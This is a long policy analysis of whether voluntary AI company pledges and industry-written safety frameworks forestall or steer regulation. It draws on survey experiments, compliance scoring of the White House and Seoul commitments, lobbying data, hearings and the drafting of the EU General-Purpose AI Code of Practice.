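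Asking people the same question twice can make them feel they ought to change their answer. That probably explains little of the result, because people who read about narrow programmes also answered twice and barely changed their answers. A more serious limitation is that respondents reacted to a simple description of what companies would do, without the accompanying warning an opponent would give in a real debate that the companies might break their word.

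The activists' answers shifted at least as much as the public's. This is surprising because the research on doctors and patients suggests that companies mainly influence people who know little, which should have made activists harder to sway. One possible reason is that strong supporters of a law start with higher support, so it can drop more. Another is that activists know how hard laws are to pass and will readily accept a smaller gain that looks certain.

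### Promises that raise support or leave it unchanged

By contrast, Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found in two studies that corporate announcements about adopting a contested practice can increase support for a law requiring it. Their examples of such practices include cage-free eggs and sustainable forestry. The effects differed by people's political orientation.

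The two findings may be compatible because they concern different laws. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require what companies had already announced (at *v*), while Malhotra and his colleagues asked about laws that went well beyond companies' promises. A company that sells only cage-free eggs has shown that a cage-free law is affordable, but has also given people a reason to think a ban on egg farming would be excessive. If AI works the same way, a promise to publish safety frameworks would make a law requiring frameworks more popular and a licensing law less popular. This would be steering, and it could happen without anyone becoming less worried about AI.

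A Swiss experiment found hardly any effect on policy preferences in either direction. *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation* (Kolcava, 2022) reports a survey of 2,112 people of voting age, conducted in late 2019, about either plastic waste from shops or emissions from imported cars. One group read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure. Another read about the industry's voluntary efforts, such as the retailers' promise to cut plastic packaging by 12,000 tonnes. A third read the second group's text followed by a mock magazine article accusing the companies of greenwashing, or exaggerating how green they are.

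Reading about voluntary efforts had no clear effect on support for laws compared with the neutral text. This is evidence against forestalling, but the Swiss study was a weaker test than the American one, because its participants read about real industries already in the news and its text didn't stress that every company had joined. People on the left and those with strong environmental views did seem to reduce their support, much like the American activists, though comparisons between subgroups are less reliable than the main result.

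People who read the accusation rated the voluntary measures' effectiveness 0.68 points lower on a seven-point scale than the neutral group did. But the accusation had no significant effect on support for strict regulation. Support for compulsory reporting was 0.16 points higher than among people who had read only the companies' side, a difference of borderline significance.

Kolcava's results suggest that people can lose faith in a promise without asking for stricter regulation, although critics of AI companies often assume that exposing a broken promise will revive demand for a law. Some participants may already have wanted as much regulation as the study let them express, especially of plastic. Others reacted to the accusation against retailers by assigning more responsibility to consumers.

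### What the AI companies promised

Governments brought many companies into the two main sets of voluntary AI commitments. An industry may struggle to organise its own pledge because each company would rather leave the burden to its rivals. A president or summit host can invite all the leading companies to sign at once and embarrass those that decline.

| | White House commitments | Seoul commitments |
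|---|---|---|
| Date | 21 July 2023 | 21 May 2024 |
| First to sign | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | 16 companies, including all seven White House signatories, xAI, Mistral, Samsung and Zhipu |
| Joined later | Eight companies in September 2023, Apple in July 2024 | Nvidia, Magic, 01.AI and MiniMax |
| Main promises | Test models before release, protect them from theft, report what they can and can't do | Publish a safety framework and set limits on acceptable risk |
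| When due | Immediately | By the Paris summit in February 2025 |

AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a copy of the White House announcement, lists eight commitments. Besides those in the table, the companies promised to share information about risks, reward outsiders who find flaws, label AI-generated content, study social harms and use AI for problems such as cancer and climate change. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) pointed out that some commitments called for outside oversight but didn't specify who would do it.

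The first version also applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so in July 2023 the companies could have kept most of their promises without changing any product. In September the White House revised the wording to cover models more powerful than each company's own best model.

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) went further and included a promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards can't keep its risks within limits. Depending on the timing, a company that kept this promise could lose its place in the market. But each company set its own limits, with input from governments only "as appropriate".

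Some signatories had already kept the most concrete promise. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had safety frameworks before the summit and that the commitments drew on them. On the line of policies, *v* was close to what these three were already doing but further from what a company like Mistral was doing.

### Did they keep their promises?

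*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 White House signatories against 30 yes-or-no criteria taken from the text of the commitments, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%.

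Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model and would let a thief run it. The average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some may have had good security that they sensibly didn't describe in public. Others, such as Salesforce, mostly didn't build the kind of models the commitment was meant to cover.

High scores could be equally misleading. The average for labelling AI-generated content was 92%, but half the companies didn't make audio or image models and got the points automatically. All 16 published what their models could do, which also helps them market those models. None met the commitment to support initiatives that help citizens understand AI and its limitations, although this understanding would help people judge the other promises.

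These scores don't show how much the promises changed companies' behavior. OpenAI might have done the same things without making any commitments at the White House. Wang and colleagues wanted companies to publish reports, within months of signing, that separated new actions from old ones, but the White House commitments included no way to monitor what the companies did.

The Seoul promise was easier to check because signatories had to publish a document by a deadline. By then, most of the original signatories had not fully kept the promise, according to The Midas Project (2025), which named Mistral, Meta and xAI among them. Some later caught up. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a nonprofit that tests AI models, includes frameworks from 12 of the 20 eventual signatories, including Meta and xAI. Of the other eight, six had published nothing, IBM had only summarised its existing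 practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counted eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones, that had not honoured the commitment. In the environmental experiments, breadth of participation accounted for most of the forestalling effect. Voters who hear that every leading company has signed may assume full participation, although only 60% of signatories kept the central promise.

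Publishing a framework is also easier than following it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria and gave them low marks, partly because vague wording made it hard to tell whether a company had kept its commitments. An outside reviewer with access to a company's records could help check. By May 2025, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had promised to commission such reviews, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025).

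A company can also weaken a framework without breaking the Seoul promise. The text allows signatories to change their approach as the science develops, provided they say so publicly and give reasons. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have updated their frameworks, according to METR's list. An update may make a framework stricter, but a company that finds a safeguard too expensive can use the same procedure to remove it.

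### Did governments wait because of the pledges?

When the White House announced the commitments, it also said that it was preparing an executive order and would seek bipartisan legislation, so it did not present them as a substitute for law. The companies agreed to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported that Yoshua Bengio welcomed the new promises at Seoul but said that other regulatory measures would "obviously have to" accompany them.

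The executive order followed in October 2023 and imposed some binding requirements. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, while the voluntary commitments stayed in place. Congress was still debating safety bills in December 2026. The commitments could have produced this sequence by forestalling binding law, but so could a divided Congress and a change of president. Officials' statements are also limited evidence, because a legislator who lost interest in a bill after the pledges might never mention them as the reason.

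There is better evidence that pledges became models for law. A draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asked companies to adopt a safety framework and give it to regulators, much as the Seoul signatories had promised. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) discusses the draft code and the Seoul commitments together, and adds that 17 Chinese developers made similar voluntary commitments. California's SB 53 also made an existing industry practice a legal duty. In these cases, voluntary action did not prevent regulation, but it may have influenced what the regulation required. This is closer to Dana and Nadler's finding than to Malhotra's, although lawmakers could have borrowed the idea simply because they thought it was good.

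The voluntary accord of September 2026 also did little to protect companies from government pressure, at least at first, because the White House's deadline for hiring outside auditors came within about three months. By making a pledge, a company can give officials a specific promise to enforce that they would not otherwise have.

### Why AI may be different from packaging

Few people can judge a developer's tests, whereas anyone can measure the recycled content of a bottle, so people may mistake a shallow AI pledge for a deep one. This should make it easier for voluntary commitments to forestall binding law. The public's unfamiliarity with AI policy should also make it easier, since the Swiss participants who resisted new information were answering questions about issues they already knew and cared about.

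Distrust of the industry works in the opposite direction. Many Americans in the Verasight survey suspected the motives behind the industry's regulatory proposals, and they may discount its pledges for the same reason. Public support for binding rules is also strong to begin with. In the AI Policy Institute poll, 65% of voters preferred required review of AI, while 22% preferred voluntary review. But these voters compared the two policies in the abstract, and they might answer differently after hearing that every major developer had already agreed to a review.

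Partial participation also achieves less in AI. Shops that stop using plastic reduce waste even if others continue. But if 19 of 20 developers refuse to help someone build a weapon, that person can still go to the twentieth. Voters who understood this would be little reassured by an almost universal pledge. The environmental experiments suggest that many would instead see high participation as a sign that the problem was under control.

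AI pledges are also less permanent than self-regulation is in Egorov and Harstad's model, where a company can never reverse it and the regulator can therefore safely stop watching. An AI developer can rewrite its safety framework, and its AI models keep changing even if the framework doesn't. Tests that were adequate for the models of 2023 may cover only a small part of what later ones can do. The situation then moves back toward what it was before the pledge, while voters still believe the pledge has solved part of the problem.

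None of the surveys of opinion on AI can show which of these differences matters most. Lundgren and Tallberg compared support for rules made by governments and by companies, but they didn't tell respondents that companies had already acted. Bullock and colleagues found a link between trust in the industry and lower support for regulation, but their survey did not test the effect of a pledge.

Researchers could fill this gap with a simple experiment. They could tell randomly assigned groups that none, half or all of the leading developers had agreed to outside audits, and describe the audits as either thorough or superficial. If support for binding law, rated on a 100-point scale, had a standard deviation of 30, about 140 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference like the one in the environmental study. Researchers could also tell another group how many companies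 had kept their earlier promises.

Every participant should then rate at least two laws, one that makes the promised audits compulsory and one that requires a licence. If the pledge raised support for the first and lowered it for the second, the average across both might show no change.

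## How do companies influence what legislators and regulators think is needed?

In the environmental experiments, voluntary programmes lowered officials' support for strict laws about as much as the public's. But officials also hear from companies in private meetings, hearings and written comments that most voters never see, and they depend more than voters do on what companies tell them. For example, an official writing a rule about an unreleased AI model usually has to ask the developer what the model can do, how its staff tested it and what a safeguard would cost.

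Developers and their trade associations clearly have a lot of access to officials, and some officials repeat their arguments. It is much harder to show that this access changed which safety measures officials wanted.

### Act now or wait?

Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, explains why it is risky for officials to wait until they know more about a new technology before regulating it, even though waiting may seem sensible. Society learns about a technology's harms mostly by using it, so officials learn only as the industry grows. A bigger industry is also better at blocking rules it dislikes, so by the time officials know which rule is best, they may be unable to pass it.

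Suppose, with invented figures, that officials have a 20% chance of knowing the right rule today, and that this rises by 10 points a year. Their chance of being able to pass it starts at 90% and falls by 10 points a year. If the two are independent, the chance of getting the right rule after *t* years is

(0.2 + 0.1*t*) × (0.9 − 0.1*t*).

The probability is 18% today, peaks at about 30% after three and a half years, and returns to 18% after seven. If the industry grows half as fast, officials lose power half as fast but also learn half as fast, so the peak is still about 30% and comes after seven years. If officials lose power half as fast but learn at the original speed, the peak rises to 50%.

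Callander looks for ways to stop market power from turning into political power. Legislators could give an independent agency authority over AI early on, though companies might then capture the agency. Legislators could also keep the sources of political power in separate firms, for example by separating the parts of the industry with the most money from those with many jobs and a popular message. He hopes that divided companies would reveal what they know when they lobby against each other. But his own work with H. Li found that more competition in the market makes it harder for officials to learn what companies know about harms.

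The argument also assumes that an industry gains political power as it grows. Callander lists four sources of that power: the number of votes an industry can deliver, where those votes are, public sympathy, and money. The AI industry has plenty of money, but the 2026 midterms suggest that it was losing sympathy as it grew. Officials can also act early and revise the rule later, as California does by reviewing each year whom SB 53 should cover. This safeguard is weaker if the industry has become strong enough to block revisions.

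### What 17 interviews found

To study how companies exert influence, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with people who follow AI policy closely. Ten were with people from think tanks, advocacy groups and other civil society organisations, five with researchers, one with a congressional staffer and one with a former staffer. They did not contact anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. They showed interviewees a list of mechanisms of influence and asked which mattered most.

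Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews. Some interviewees worried that companies set the agenda for regulation by publishing their own safety practices, such as Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. An official can use such a document as a first draft, and the company that wrote it already complies with it. This mechanism comes closest to steering, though Wei and colleagues add that such practices can be beneficial. Another interviewee thought that the focus on chatbots and image generators had drawn attention away from AI in policing, surveillance and war.

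Advocacy came up in thirteen interviews. It includes private meetings, dinners and panels as well as formal lobbying. One interviewee said elected officials find it hard to refuse lobbyists because refusing looks like a snub. Trade associations can also make a position look like an industry consensus, which governments often defer to.

Academic capture, which came up in ten interviews, means influencing officials through researchers. University laboratories often can't afford the computing power to study large models, so they work with companies, on questions that suit those companies. A company can also support academics who already agree with it. Endowing a chair for a professor who sincerely opposes licensing changes nobody's mind, but legislators may then hear more from that professor and less from one who favours licensing.

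Nine interviews covered information management, in which companies choose what officials get to know. Some interviewees noted that OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, and that companies said little about their training data. Others complained that companies publicised examples of responsible use to make regulation seem less necessary.

Most interviewees feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to keep out competitors, which is what economists originally meant by "regulatory capture."

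These numbers show how many experts considered a mechanism important, not how often companies used it or whether it worked. Showing the experts a list probably prompted some of their answers, and company staff might have described the same dinners as ordinary consultation. The interviews are also nearly three years old. Only four experts thought donations were already important, but AI super PACs have since spent tens of millions of dollars on an election.

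News coverage is no easier to interpret. Birhane and colleagues found lobbying in 40% of 25 articles from a collection that experts compiled, but in only 3% of 75 Reuters articles from a systematic search. The experts may have chosen unusual cases, or lobbying may seldom make the news because it happens in private. The categories were also hard to apply. Before discussing their differences, each article's two coders chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35.

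### What senators said at six hearings

Hearings are better evidence than interviews because anyone can check what people said and when. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach sorted passages of about three lines into themes and looked for ideas that company witnesses and senators shared. Three ideas kept recurring: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies serve the national interest by building it.

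The belief that nobody can stop AI matters most for safety measures because it leads people to rule out a pause before anyone has debated one. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, acknowledged that some experts wanted a pause but said, "I don't think it's going to happen."

Leach argues that senators took these ideas from the industry, and the order of some remarks is consistent with this. At the first hearing, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AI might one day help cure cancer but that current systems couldn't. At the second, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without mentioning that current systems couldn't do it.

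In another of Leach's examples, William Dally of Nvidia told the third hearing that the AI genie was out of the bottle. Senator Cory Booker had already used the same image at the first hearing, so he can't have got it from Dally's testimony. The expression is common, and senators may have believed in technological progress long before they met an AI executive.

The witness list was less one-sided than Leach suggests. Leach counts ten of sixteen participants as industry representatives, but elsewhere says there were 21 witnesses. The ten appear to include Yoshua Bengio, whom Leach places in both academia and industry and who had signed an open letter calling for a pause. They also include the head of Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection and could gain from rules against deepfakes. The developers did not always argue for light rules either. Altman proposed licensing at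 the first hearing.

The study shows that senators and executives described AI in similar ways. To show that the executives changed the senators' minds, a researcher would need to compare what each senator said before and after meeting the executives, and then look at the bills that followed.

### Who answers when governments ask for comments?

Written consultations are open to everyone, so they could make up for an unbalanced witness list. Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared three such consultations in *Lost in Translation*. They classified the respondents, examined how each government publicised its consultation, and looked for evidence that it used the responses.

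| | United States | Australia | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI models that anyone can download | Safe and responsible AI | A plan for ethical AI |
| Open for comment | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | 1 June to 4 August 2023 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 |
| Responses | 326 | 510, of which 447 are public | 73 |
| Largest group | Individuals, 74% | Individuals, 36% | Academics, 58% |
| Companies and trade bodies | 12% | 30% | 25% |
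| Evidence that comments were used | Almost none | Some | A general statement |

Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the governments really listened to citizens. Australia came closest, with roundtables, an online town hall and a report that linked some of its plans to particular comments. It responded to suggestions from the software company Salesforce, an insurance association and an anonymous individual, among others.

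Officials may have already made the important choices by the time they publish a draft and invite comments. One of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed thought that the stage before anyone drafts a proposal might matter most. In Colombia, officials consulted academics and industry leaders before they asked the public. They published the final plan six days after public comments closed, with the same structure and content as the draft, so the public consultation seems to have given no one much influence, though a government that ignores public comments isn't necessarily listening to companies.

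Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, to test whether companies use comments to overwhelm regulators with evidence. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal requests about AI, then dropped duplicates, mass campaigns and anything shorter than two pages, which left 2,664. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and compared commenters while holding comment length constant.

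In comments to agencies, government bodies, universities, civil society groups and trade associations all cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, which suggests that businesses were not flooding agencies with technical evidence. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which relied mostly on websites.

About half of the comments from businesses cited the organisation's own work at least once, but this share was not reliably higher than for other groups. Just 38 commenters accounted for 55% of all self-citation: 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. Tran and colleagues say in their discussion that businesses refer to their own research most often, but by their own figures it made up 16% of the research businesses cited, compared with 40% for universities. Businesses stood out more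 for how many of their own papers had not been peer reviewed when they cited them, at 64% compared with 38% for universities.

The study is good evidence that companies do not gain an information advantage through public comments. It is weaker evidence about their influence as a whole, for several reasons. The business group includes firms of every kind, not just AI developers. The method is also better at recognising self-citations to research papers than to websites, so it may miss many references to company blogs. An engineer's account of how a safety test works can be valuable without citing anything. Companies that can meet the regulator in person also have less need to write well-referenced comments.

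Trade associations may make some of the legal arguments for their members, so that a company can submit a short letter about its own experience. Associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, and government documents more than twice as often.

Tran and colleagues couldn't measure whether any comment changed a rule, because many of the requests have not yet led to one. In research on other subjects, early studies found little sign that business had special influence, but later studies with more data found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have more effect on final rules. A 2026 study of 854 federal rules by Alexander Love found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cite a comment to show a court that they considered it, so a regulator who mentions a developer's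 comment has not necessarily followed it.

### How much do companies spend on lobbying?

American companies must report what they spend on lobbying the federal government. The table shows spending from April to June 2026, as reported by Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). The earlier figures also draw on Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) and *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), and on *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*.

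| Company | April to June 2026 | Earlier figure for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.99 million | $5.8 million, July to September 2025 |
| Google | $3.57 million | $3.6 million, July to September 2025 |
| Microsoft | $2.69 million | $2 million, July to September 2025 |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million | $3.1 million, all of 2025 |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million | $4.9 million, all of 2025 |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million | $1 million, January to March 2026 |

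Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying from July to September 2026, again the most of any large technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI still spend much less than Meta, but their spending is growing faster. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the watchdog group POGO, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying from July to September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. Its totals aren't comparable with those in the table. They imply that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the previous quarter, but the table's figures add up to $4.4 million. One possible reason is that POGO added lobbying firms' reports to the companies' own. A company's report is meant to include what it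 pays those firms, as LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data* explains, so adding both would count that money twice.

These companies also employ many lobbyists. Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, counted 324 working for Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI from April to June 2026, or about three for every five members of Congress. Bloomberg Government calculated that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, about 2% of the $5.33 billion that LegiList counts for all federal lobbying that year.

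These totals don't show how much money went toward lobbying on safety rules, or whether it was spent supporting or opposing them. Filings list the subjects a company lobbied on but don't divide the spending among them. Meta listed AI transparency alongside child safety, privacy and energy. Anthropic listed safety standards alongside export controls, military procurement and health care. Some of Anthropic's lobbying in 2026 was probably defensive, since the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the company in June and its models went offline.

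Anthropic has supported some safety laws and outspends OpenAI, so the head of one advocacy group was wrong to tell POGO that all of the money was against regulation. But public-interest groups have far fewer lobbyists than the industry. Wei and colleagues cite a count by the advocacy group Public Citizen in which industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. Even if companies disagree about a bill, officials will mostly hear about options that at least one company can accept.

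### People who move between government and industry

Companies also hire people whom officials already know and trust. In interviews with Wei and colleagues, two experts independently brought up Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs. In office he had a reputation as a critic of the technology industry. He later advised the French developer Mistral, in which he held shares, and lobbied for a provision in the European Union's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements.

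Another interviewee recalled that the top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. The aide may have helped Microsoft get the second place, but a company of its size might have had two anyway.

Birhane and colleagues found ten cases of the revolving door in the 100 articles they analyzed: six American, three British and one French. In four of the cases, officials owned part of a company while in office. Ownership is a more direct conflict of interest than a past job, because an official who owns shares can gain immediately from a lenient decision.

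A staffer who hopes to work for an AI developer may avoid annoying it while still in government, and a list of job changes won't show that influence. The experts disagreed about how serious the problem already was. Some expected it to grow once AI rules were in force, because companies would want to hire the people who had written them. One said ethics offices are poorly prepared because their staff often don't know what the various jobs at AI companies involve.

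### Does industry expertise improve rules?

Companies reply that officials would write worse rules without them, and they have a good case. Developers know what their tests can detect, how long they take and which safeguards fail. Officials without this knowledge might require an impossible test, which would protect nobody. In a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, respondents said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations.

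Companies rarely provide expertise without also promoting their own interests. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked on cybercrime. They gave legislators "a mix of genuinely helpful information" and points that suited the company. Legislators who lack the knowledge to tell the two apart have to accept or reject both.

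The same problem affects technical staff in Congress, some of whom work in positions that companies help to fund. One interviewee thought that offices with more technical expertise were less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. The staff may have recognised unworkable ideas, or they may have learned to see regulation as their sponsors do. The interviews can't distinguish between these explanations.

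Officials can safely rely on a company's advice when somebody else can check it. If a developer says that a test takes six months, officials can ask its competitors or an outside laboratory. They have much less reason to defer to the developer on how much risk the public should accept, because knowing how a model works doesn't qualify anyone to decide that for other people. Some interviewees complained that companies prefer to argue about technical details, which they know best, and that this turns a political question into a technical debate that few others can join.

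### Can officials get independent information?

In the medical studies, money had little effect on how obstetricians treated patients who were doctors. Officials might gain similar protection by employing people who can test AI models. Britain set up a government institute for this in 2023, and the United States followed with one inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Wei and colleagues recommend fully funding the American agency. But government testers still need access to the models, and developers can offer the institutes' best staff much higher salaries.

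Wei and colleagues suggest funding research from other sources and giving universities access to data and computing power, which would help academics who now depend on companies for money and computers. Private philanthropy only partly solves the problem, because some of the largest donors to AI safety research have also invested in Anthropic. Public money avoids that conflict of interest, but a government that wants its own companies to win a race with China may not be neutral either.

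Disclosure is cheaper than the other two options, but most interviewees doubted it would be enough. One thought requiring officials to disclose their meetings with lobbyists would help slightly. It would at least let researchers compare who met an official with what the official then proposed.

In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six people from the nonprofit METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In mid-November OpenAI announced assessment agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organisations publish independently on an agreed range of subjects, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask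 them to delay publication. Even a short delay could keep findings from Congress until after a vote.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison overstates how independent METR's staff are, because bank examiners work for the government and a bank can't choose or remove them.

METR has nonetheless used its access to produce information that Anthropic had not given the public. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. It concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated this acceleration. In an earlier review of that report, METR saw examples withheld from the public version and judged from them that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker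 than the published evidence suggested. An official who relied on the public report could have overestimated the time left to write rules and the strength of existing safeguards.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the acceleration, because it might help other developers speed up. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions prevent readers from checking METR's estimate. A law could require developers to show officials the unredacted evidence without publishing it, which would keep it from competitors. Officials could then read the missing passages themselves instead of relying on Anthropic's or METR's account of them.

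## What happens when companies write the safety standards?

An official who can't judge whether an AI model is safe can still check whether its developer ran certain tests and published certain documents. Once those steps count as proof of safety under a standard, officials tend to ask for them, and anyone who wants something else has to explain why the standard isn't enough. Whoever writes the standard can therefore shape demand for safety measures for years without further lobbying.

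AI developers wrote the first safety frameworks in 2023, and less than two years later the same basic design appeared in an official European code. Starting early helped the companies influence the form of the rules, but they did not fully control the content, because independent experts added requirements that some companies had opposed.

### Four kinds of standard

| Kind | Who writes it | How it can gain legal force |
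|---|---|---|
| Company policy | One developer | A law can make the company publish and follow it, as SB 53 does |
| Industry guidance | A body that companies fund, such as the Frontier Model Forum | Regulators can copy it, and courts can treat it as evidence of reasonable care |
| Formal technical standard | A committee of a recognised standards organisation | Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the matching legal duties |
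| Official code | Experts or officials whom a government appoints | The government can accept it as a way to show compliance |

Laws need standards because legislators rarely define safety precisely. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025), a critique of AI regulation, found that the AI Act and President Biden's executive order often used words such as "robust" and "reliable" without specifying what they meant in practice. Someone has to turn these words into tests with pass marks, and the people best able to do so often work for the companies that will be tested.

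### The safety framework, from company policy to European code

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It sorts models into levels by how dangerous their abilities are, and each level requires stronger safeguards than the one below. Anthropic modelled the levels on the biosafety levels laboratories use for handling germs. But Anthropic defined the AI levels, chose the tests and judged the results itself, whereas a laboratory doesn't define its own biosafety levels.

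Anthropic's policy cost the company little at the time. Yew and Judge point out in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that Anthropic assured customers it would "not alter current uses of Claude or disrupt availability of our products." But the policy also committed Anthropic to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards to handle, which might have been very expensive later.

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Both had the same basic design as Anthropic's. In November 2024, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had founded in July 2023, published guidance describing the common components of such frameworks. By then, companies had also promised frameworks to governments at the Seoul summit. Several companies now used similar terms, which could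 easily be mistaken for a technical consensus.

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm, but it doesn't say how. The European Commission appointed independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, to write a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice that would fill in the details. About 1,000 people and organisations took part in the consultations, and the Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025.

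| Choice | In the early company frameworks | In the EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Main document | The company writes its own policy | The company writes its own framework and gives it to the Commission's AI Office |
| What triggers safeguards | Levels of dangerous ability | "Risk tiers", defined mainly by a model's abilities |
| Who sets the levels | The company | The company, which must justify them |
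| Which risks count | The company decides | Every company must cover weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and look for others |
| Outside evaluation | Mostly optional | Normally required, with exceptions |
| Serious incidents | No common deadline | Report to the AI Office, within days for the gravest |

The first three rows show how much of the companies' design carried over. The experts could have set the same danger thresholds for every company, as regulators do for pollutants, but they let each propose its own. One consequence, described in GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, is that companies still have considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risks, and their results are hard to compare because they use different methods, baselines and reporting formats.

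The lower rows show what the experts added. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracked, but three months later the code required companies to assess harmful manipulation. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Google, Amazon and Meta, had complained in March that outside risk assessments would be burdensome. The assessments stayed in the code, although a company can avoid one if its model is similar to another that has proved safe, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator.

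Another addition came from outside the AI industry. Developers must decide who oversees risk, who manages it, who supports and monitors that work, and who independently checks it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that these duties reflect best practice in other safety-critical industries. (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI.) Developers must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. AI developers have no advantage in writing such rules, since banks and airlines have used similar ones for years.

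This history meets part of the test for steering. Before 2023 nobody was asking for a safety framework by name, and the code's design favours companies that already had one. The companies' documents also very likely influenced the experts, who would otherwise have had to invent a format. But it isn't clear that the experts would have chosen something more demanding if the companies had published nothing. The AI Act already called for risk assessment, and a written plan for doing it is a fairly obvious requirement.

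### Who had access to the drafting?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a watchdog that campaigns against corporate lobbying, and the German group LobbyControl investigated the code's drafting. Their report, *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), found that the Commission invited model developers to special workshops with the experts leading the drafting. Most other participants could take part only in more limited ways, such as voting online for the questions they wanted the experts to answer. The two groups argued that the extra access helped large technology companies weaken the code.

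The Commission's stated reason for the workshops was that developers were the code's main addressees. This is a sensible reason to consult them about what is feasible, but a weaker reason to give them more time than others to discuss which risks to include, because the people exposed to a risk have at least as much stake in that decision as the company that creates it.

The list of risks did get shorter. The first draft included large-scale discrimination and the use of AI to automate AI research, but neither is among the four risks that every company must assess in the final version. Companies may have caused these cuts, since the workshops gave them an opportunity to influence the list. But the experts may instead have concluded that discrimination fitted better under other parts of the AI Act.

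### Who signed, and what has happened since

By 1 August 2025, 26 companies had signed the code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and the European developers Mistral and Aleph Alpha, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Anthropic also signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign any of it, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. The Chinese companies Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed either, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

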